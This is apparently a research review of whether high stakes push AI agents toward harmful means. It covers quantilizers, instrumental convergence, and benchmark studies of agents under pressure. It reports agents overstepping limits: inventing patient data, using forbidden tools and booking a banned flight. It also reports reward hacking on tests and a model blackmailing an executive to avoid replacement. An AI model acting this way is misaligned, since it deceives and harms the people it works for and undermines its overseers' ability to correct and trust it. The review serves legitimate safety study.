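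Best-of-n sampling has a similar but less useful bound. It can select an action only if that action is among the n samples, and the probability of that is at most nP(a). Its expected harm is therefore at most n times the ordinary level, so the guarantee weakens as the search widens. In the example with flukes, taking the best of 10,000 candidates almost always yields a fluke. Picking at random from the top hundred yields one about 10 percent of the time, and the average true value is about 2.4. An agent can therefore search widely without always taking the highest-scoring candidate. Penalizing departures from a reference policy gives no such guarantee, because the penalty limits the average departure, not the increase in any one action's probability.

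The strength of the guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary actions are. If one in a thousand of them is catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 might choose only catastrophic actions. The bound also applies to each choice separately, so the total risk grows with the number of choices. A quantilizer also never takes an action that would have no chance of being taken ordinarily, so it can't use any means that nobody would have tried.

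Raising the stakes doesn't weaken the bound as long as q stays fixed. But a designer who cares more about success, and no more about the possible harm, will want a smaller q, which allows more harm.

### Charging an agent for thought

Another proposal, from *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, is to penalize computation in an agent's goal, so that the agent settles for a satisfactory plan instead of looking for the highest-scoring one. The post illustrates this with a machine that sells tickets numbered at random between 0 and 1. The player can buy any number of tickets but cash in only the highest.

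If each ticket costs c, the player should stop on reaching 1 − √(2c), by the same calculation as for the shoppers' reservation price. With c = 0.005, this threshold is 0.9, and reaching it takes ten tickets on average.

This stopping rule makes the player a quantilizer with q = 0.1, because the first ticket above 0.9 is a random draw from the top tenth of all tickets. The charge therefore gives the player the quantilizer's guarantee, at least while the stakes stay the same.

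High enough stakes would outweigh any fixed charge. If the prizes are a hundred times larger, the player should hold out for at least 0.99 in the original units and buy a hundred tickets on average. The fraction q falls to 0.01, so the bound on harm becomes ten times weaker. If one ticket in a thousand is a worthless forgery that appears to carry a winning number, the player's chance of ending up with one rises from about 1 percent to about 9 percent. A fixed charge therefore restrains the agent less the more it cares about the outcome. Raising the charge in proportion to the stakes would keep q the same, but the designer would have to know how much the agent values success.

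An agent might also avoid the charge by passing its thinking to another program. According to the post, an agent that searches little is less likely to find this trick, so even a poorly designed charge offers some protection against being avoided. That protection weakens over time, because an agent that escapes the charge once no longer has a reason to limit its search. If the chance of escape were 1 percent at each step, the chance of escaping within a hundred steps would be 63 percent. The argument also assumes that the agent starts with modest stakes, since high stakes would make it worthwhile to search until it found the trick.

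## AI agents under pressure to reach a target

A means can work just as the agent expected and still do harm, because the agent's goal may leave out much of what people care about. For example, a sales program can achieve its goal of winning customers by lying to them. Designers try to prevent this by forbidding harmful means, but they can forbid only what they foresee. If higher stakes widen an agent's search, the agent should find more means that nobody thought to forbid.

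Researchers have put many AI agents under pressure to reach a target, and most of the agents sometimes broke rules to do so. These experiments only weakly support the argument about search. The pressure usually comes with an obstacle that blocks the permitted means, and the harmful means is often one the agent knew about from the start. None of the experiments measured how many means the agent considered.

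### From finding a harmful means to choosing it

If 1 percent of the candidate means are harmful and not forbidden, an agent that examines n candidates at random finds at least one of these with probability 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 10 percent when n is 10 and 95 percent when n is 300. More rules help, but a wider search can cancel the benefit. If they cut the share to 0.1 percent, an agent that examines 3,000 candidates still finds a harmful one 95 percent of the time. Rules may help even less than this because of what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the *nearest unblocked strategy*. When designers forbid one harmful plan, the agent's next choice is likely to be the most similar plan that the rule doesn't cover.

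An agent that searches more widely may find more harmful means without being more likely to choose one. Suppose 1 percent of the possible means are harmful, and these are no better than the others at reaching the target. The best of 300 candidates is then harmful 1 percent of the time, as is the best of 10. A wider search makes harm more likely only if harmful means have some advantage, the agent gives their harm too little weight, and it can carry them out before anyone stops it.

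An agent can end up using harmful means simply because the harmless ones don't work. The table models an agent that examines candidates one at a time, ignores harm, takes the first that reaches the target, and gives up after examining a set number. One candidate in a hundred is harmful, and the harmful ones always reach the target. The table gives the chance that the agent ends up using a harmful one.

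| Share of harmless means that reach the target | Agent gives up after 10 | Agent gives up after 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 8% | 17% |
| None | 10% | 95% |

Higher stakes give the agent a reason to persist for longer before it gives up. This makes no difference when half of the harmless means work, because the agent soon finds one, but it makes a great difference when none work. So on this model, high stakes are dangerous mainly when the harmless means are blocked, and an experiment has to vary the stakes and the blocking separately to show what each contributes.

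High stakes can also lead an agent to use a harmful means that it already knew about, without any further search. Suppose a permitted means succeeds with probability 0.6, a forbidden one succeeds with probability 0.9, and the agent treats breaking the rule as a loss of 30. If success is worth S, the forbidden means adds 0.3S in expected value, so the agent obeys the rule until S reaches 100 and breaks it above that. A designer could prevent this by making the rule absolute or by making the loss grow in proportion to the stakes.

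### Means that help with almost any goal

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with harmless goals may still behave harmfully. For example, sufficiently advanced systems would tend to improve themselves, whatever their designers built them to do. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. A program whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible will resist being switched off if it predicts that fewer paperclips would be made without it.

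If the thesis is right, it supplies one of the missing steps in the argument about search. Taking resources that other people need would help an agent reach nearly any target, so some harmful means should score well no matter how the designers specify the goal.

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that the usefulness of power doesn't show that an agent would try to take it on a catastrophic scale. Robbery would help many people with their plans, but few of them attempt it. Using decision theory, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that rational agents with randomly chosen desires would lean toward leaving less to chance, preserving their own desires and keeping more options open later. Gallow found no such bias toward the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. The thesis also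 fails outright for some goals, such as using as few resources as possible, an example given in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*.

Instrumental convergence doesn't by itself imply that an agent will seek more power when more is at stake. As with search, higher stakes make acquiring resources worthwhile only if it takes some effort that doesn't grow with the stakes. An agent with a modest task and an easy way to do it has little reason to acquire more resources.

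### Targets that honest work can't reach

In one test, an AI agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, or the trial might be canceled. Only 30 patients in the database qualified, and another 25 had a test result just above the cutoff. The agent, which ran on Minimax-M2.7, treated these 25 results as probably data-entry errors, without any evidence, and replaced them with invented results that qualified.

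*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios that each give an agent a role, rules to respect, a task with several steps and a numerical target that conflicts with the rules. Some of the automated checks have deliberate loopholes. For example, one confirms only that a safety record exists, without examining its contents.

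Every scenario has a mandated version, in which the instructions demand the result, and an incentivized version, in which they only mention what reaching the target would bring, such as a good chance that a journal will accept a paper. A panel of up to four language models rated each run for severity, and Li and colleagues counted the run as a violation if the median rating indicated an intentional breach. The table shows five of the 12 models they tested. The last row covers all 473 pairs of runs in which a model completed both versions.

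| Model | Violations, incentivized | Violations, mandated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% |
| All 12 models | 29% | 34% |

Instructions that demanded the result made only a modest difference overall, and GPT-5.5 broke rules less often under them. Li and colleagues suggest that an explicit demand, unlike a softer incentive, can trigger a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

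Neither version lowers the stakes of meeting the target, so the benchmark can't show how violations change with the stakes. The files and tools are also identical in both versions, so it can't show how often the same models would cheat if honest work were enough. The setting of a task seems to matter far more than the wording of the target. Two scenarios involved nearly the same analysis of experimental data, and both gave the models something to lose. Models preparing a journal submission manipulated the data in 66.7 percent of runs, while models preparing a research grant renewal did so in 4.5 percent.

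This benchmark comes closer to testing search than most, because the agent has to discover for itself how to get around a check. But its designers planted many of the openings, and the agents typically broke rules stated in their instructions. The trial recruiter, for example, violated an instruction to recruit only patients who met the medical criteria. The argument about search is about means that no rule covers, but a rule already covered this violation, so a longer list of rules would not have prevented it.

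Some violations may occur because the agent takes a narrower view of the problem. Li and colleagues describe *constraint collapse*, in which an agent focuses so heavily on the target that it fails to consider the relevant rules. People under stress may similarly neglect whatever seems secondary to their main task. An agent that overlooks a rule is willing to use more means, even if it has not examined any more of them. When Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge its own runs, the models recognized 83 percent of their violations as unethical, so they had the relevant knowledge but did not act on it. They could have forgotten the rule during the task, or remembered it and decided to break it.

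Claude Opus 4.7 faced the same targets and loopholes as the other models but committed no violations in 80 runs, so this kind of pressure doesn't make violations inevitable. Because the test had only 40 scenarios, the model's true failure rate could still be as high as about 9 percent of scenarios. Newer models are not reliably better. Five of nine had lower violation rates than their predecessors and four had higher ones, including GPT-5.5, whose predecessor GPT-5.1 broke rules in only 6.3 percent of runs.

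### A safe tool that always fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents both a safe tool and a harmful one for the same task, so they did not have to search for a means. The tasks simulated work on computer security, biology, chemistry or the spread of AI systems. The instructions named the harmful tool, forbade its use and explained the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, which the agent learned it had not caused, so only the harmful tool could complete the task.

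If the agent neither used the harmful tool nor finished, it received up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. Depending on the scenario, the messages warned of deadlines, financial losses, shrinking resources or the agent's own replacement, or promised it more influence or less oversight. Later messages came from more senior people. Across 979 scenarios, each repeated with six kinds of pressure, the 12 models used the harmful tool in an average of 18.6 percent of cases without pressure and 46.9 percent by the highest level.

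Misuse occurred in nearly a fifth of cases when a safe tool was blocked, even before anyone mentioned a deadline or a loss. For Qwen 3 8B, a small model, the rate was 57.8 percent.

The rise to 46.9 percent is harder to interpret because the second figure is cumulative. An agent without pressure had one round of up to 12 turns, while an agent that kept refusing went through 13 such rounds, and a single use of the harmful tool in any of them counted. If pressure had no effect, the chance of misuse in each scenario would stay the same from round to round. A first-round misuse share of p would then grow to 1 − (1 − p)^13 after 13 rounds if that chance were the same in every scenario, and to less if it varied between scenarios.

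| Model | Misuse without pressure | Misuse by the highest pressure | Most that 13 unchanged rounds could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |

Of the 12 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash exceeds the maximum. It clearly became more likely to misuse the tool as the test went on, but the cause could have been the pressure messages, the repeated failures of the safe tool, or both. Pressure may well have affected the other models, but the averages don't establish that it did. A control group that went through 13 rounds without pressure messages would show whether the messages had an effect.

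Sehwag and colleagues also report that much of the misuse came immediately after a pressure message, including more than 90 percent of GPT-4o's. This timing is better evidence that the messages mattered. But an agent that gave up in one round acted again only when the next message arrived, and GPT-4o gave up unusually often.

Even a clear effect of the messages would not be an effect of the stakes alone, because a message could combine a larger loss with a closer deadline and a more powerful sender. A closer deadline gives the agent a reason to search less, since delay becomes more harmful. Less oversight lowers the agent's risk of being caught cheating but doesn't change the value of success.

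Renaming the harmful tools had an effect comparable to that of the pressure. When Sehwag and colleagues gave them innocent-sounding names but kept the warnings, average misuse rose from 46.9 to 64.2 percent, and misuse by OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent. Yet when asked directly, the models said in more than 99 percent of cases that they were not allowed to use these tools.

### The same dead end without the urgency

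*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that had to get a traveler to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without using air travel. It checked the rail routes, found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, and retried several times. It then reasoned that the urgency justified an exception and booked a flight. Without the urgent wording, an agent that also found no permitted route apologized and said so.

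This comparison comes closest of any in these benchmarks to isolating the effect of the stakes, because the permitted means fail in both versions. It also fits the lower row of the table of harmless means, where persistence matters most. But Jiang and Tang present it as a case study and don't give rates for the two versions. Also, urgent wording can convey a demand for action as well as the importance of arriving on time.

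The case gives little support to the idea that the agent found a harmful means by searching widely. Flying is an obvious way to get to Tokyo, and the rule already covered it. Jiang and Tang describe the repeated failures as a "cognitive funnel" that narrows the agent's decisions. The agent kept looking for a train until it had no more to try, and then changed its mind about the rule.

Jiang and Tang's main experiment measured the share of rules that agents obeyed and how often they achieved their goals. It used adapted versions of existing tests of travel planning, web browsing and software tools, along with a medical scenario. Jiang and Tang created pressure by setting rules that conflicted with what the user wanted, and in some cases no permitted plan could succeed. An agent also counted as successful if it achieved the goal by breaking a rule or correctly refused an impossible task.

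| Model | Rules obeyed: low pressure | Rules obeyed: high pressure | Goals achieved: low pressure | Goals achieved: high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 32% | 13% | 9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% | 33% | 12% | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43% | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 47% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 55% | 61% | 69% |

All five models obeyed fewer rules under pressure. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents trade safety for success. GPT-4o's results fit this conclusion, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's do not, because it broke more rules and also achieved fewer of its goals.

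The models also seem to have failed in different ways. GPT-4o tended to acknowledge a rule in its written reasoning and then argue for an exception, while Qwen3-8B seldom did, and Jiang and Tang think it mostly lost track of its rules. This comparison is less certain because GPT-4o itself rated the written reasoning. In a preliminary test, agents broke more rules when their tasks ran beyond fifty steps or their tools became unreliable, even though nobody had told them anything urgent depended on the result. Some of the violations in long, frustrating tasks may therefore have nothing to do with stakes.

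One remedy kept the urgent messages and failed attempts away from the part of the agent that plans. This reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop in obedience from 22 to 13 percentage points, but GPT-4o's only from 17 to 15. Asking GPT-4o to check its own plans for violations made its drop slightly larger.

### Desperation-like states

Researchers can also look for the effects of pressure inside a model. For *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. These patterns influence what the model does, though Anthropic stresses that they don't show that it feels anything.

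In one test, the model had to write a program to meet an impossible speed requirement. The pattern for "desperate" grew stronger after each failure and peaked when the model considered a solution that would pass the tests without solving the general problem. It faded once that solution passed. In another test, an early version of the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned a compromising secret about the executive responsible. It used blackmail in 22 percent of runs. Artificially strengthening the "desperate" pattern increased both the cheating and the blackmail, and strengthening the "calm" pattern reduced both.

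These interventions leave the task, the available means and the stated stakes unchanged, so they show that an internal state can make a model more willing to use a harmful means even when it has no more to gain. They don't show whether the state also changes how many means the model considers. In the programming test, the state followed repeated failure, so it may be a response to blocked means more than to high stakes.

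Another of Anthropic's tests varied only how serious a situation was. A user told the model what dose of a painkiller they had taken and asked for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the model's internal pattern for "afraid" grew stronger and the one for "calm" weakened. So a model's internal activity can respond to the stakes described in a message. The test measured this activity just before the model replied, and did not measure whether the model then considered more ways to help.

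*System cards*, in which developers report their tests of new models, contain similar findings. According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the "desperate" pattern rose steadily while the model tried to prove an unprovable statement, then dropped sharply when it took a trivial shortcut. But the digest also reports that cheating on tasks increased more than any other kind of misbehavior late in training, and that researchers traced at least some of these effects to training data that reinforced related behavior. A model may therefore cheat under pressure partly because cheating was rewarded before. Anthropic has been removing training tasks that reward misbehavior, and reports that such cheating becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

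Calm isn't always safer either. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same digest, reports that the patterns for "peaceful" and "relaxed" were among the causes of aggressive actions because they reduced how much the model deliberated. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, weakening the pattern for "nervous" increased blackmail. An agent can do harm because it is under strain or because it doesn't stop to think, and neither requires a wide search for means.

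### Changing only the stated stakes

The simplest way to isolate the effect of stakes is to keep the task the same and change only what the model is told is at stake. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, decoding letters and counting zeros in a table. The models answered 68.6 percent of questions correctly when promised $0.50 for each correct answer and 68.1 percent when told there was no payment. Telling them to act as human participants made no difference either.

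Belotti and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model always makes the greatest effort its design allows. That is too strong, because many of these models can write longer or shorter chains of reasoning. The experiment limited this variation by setting adjustable models to high effort and capping all answers, including the reasoning, at 2,048 tokens. On four of the eight tasks, accuracy was already 90 percent or more. The models also had no way to receive or spend the money, so the promise may not have raised the stakes for them.

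Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried to avoid this last problem by offering each model something it appeared to value. They first had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies or saving the lives of different groups. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to them predicted 94 percent of new ones. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking.

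Three other language models compared the entries without being told which outcome was on offer. They chose the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, a result that chance could explain. Other changes to the instructions had much larger effects.

| Difference between the two sets of instructions | How often judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
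| Added appeal stressing the contest's importance and the need to do well, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could therefore write better than they did, so the first result wasn't due to a lack of room for improvement. They also responded to some consequences, since they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. But they did not write better to win outcomes they had chosen in another setting. An agent that worked to bring about what it preferred, as decision theory assumes, should have tried harder for the higher-ranked outcome.

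The successful appeal combined a statement about importance with a demand for good work, so we can't tell which mattered. The same doubt applies to the pressure messages in the agent benchmarks. A model may respond to a message about a looming bankruptcy because the message includes an instruction to get the job done, not because the model values the result more. This is only an inference, since writing an essay differs from choosing between a broken tool and a forbidden one.

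Threats may change how much a model writes without improving its performance. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that promising money to Mistral 7B, a small model, lowered its performance by a little under 2 percent and shortened its answers by 3 percent. The threat of losing money lengthened its answers by 4 percent but did not reliably change its performance. Both raised the motivation the model reported before it began, so a model's description of its own motivation is a poor guide to what it will do.

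None of these experiments measured how many approaches the models considered, and some of the tasks gave them little to search for. A model asked to add three numbers already has a reliable way to do it, so it would have had no reason to look for another even if it cared about the bonus.
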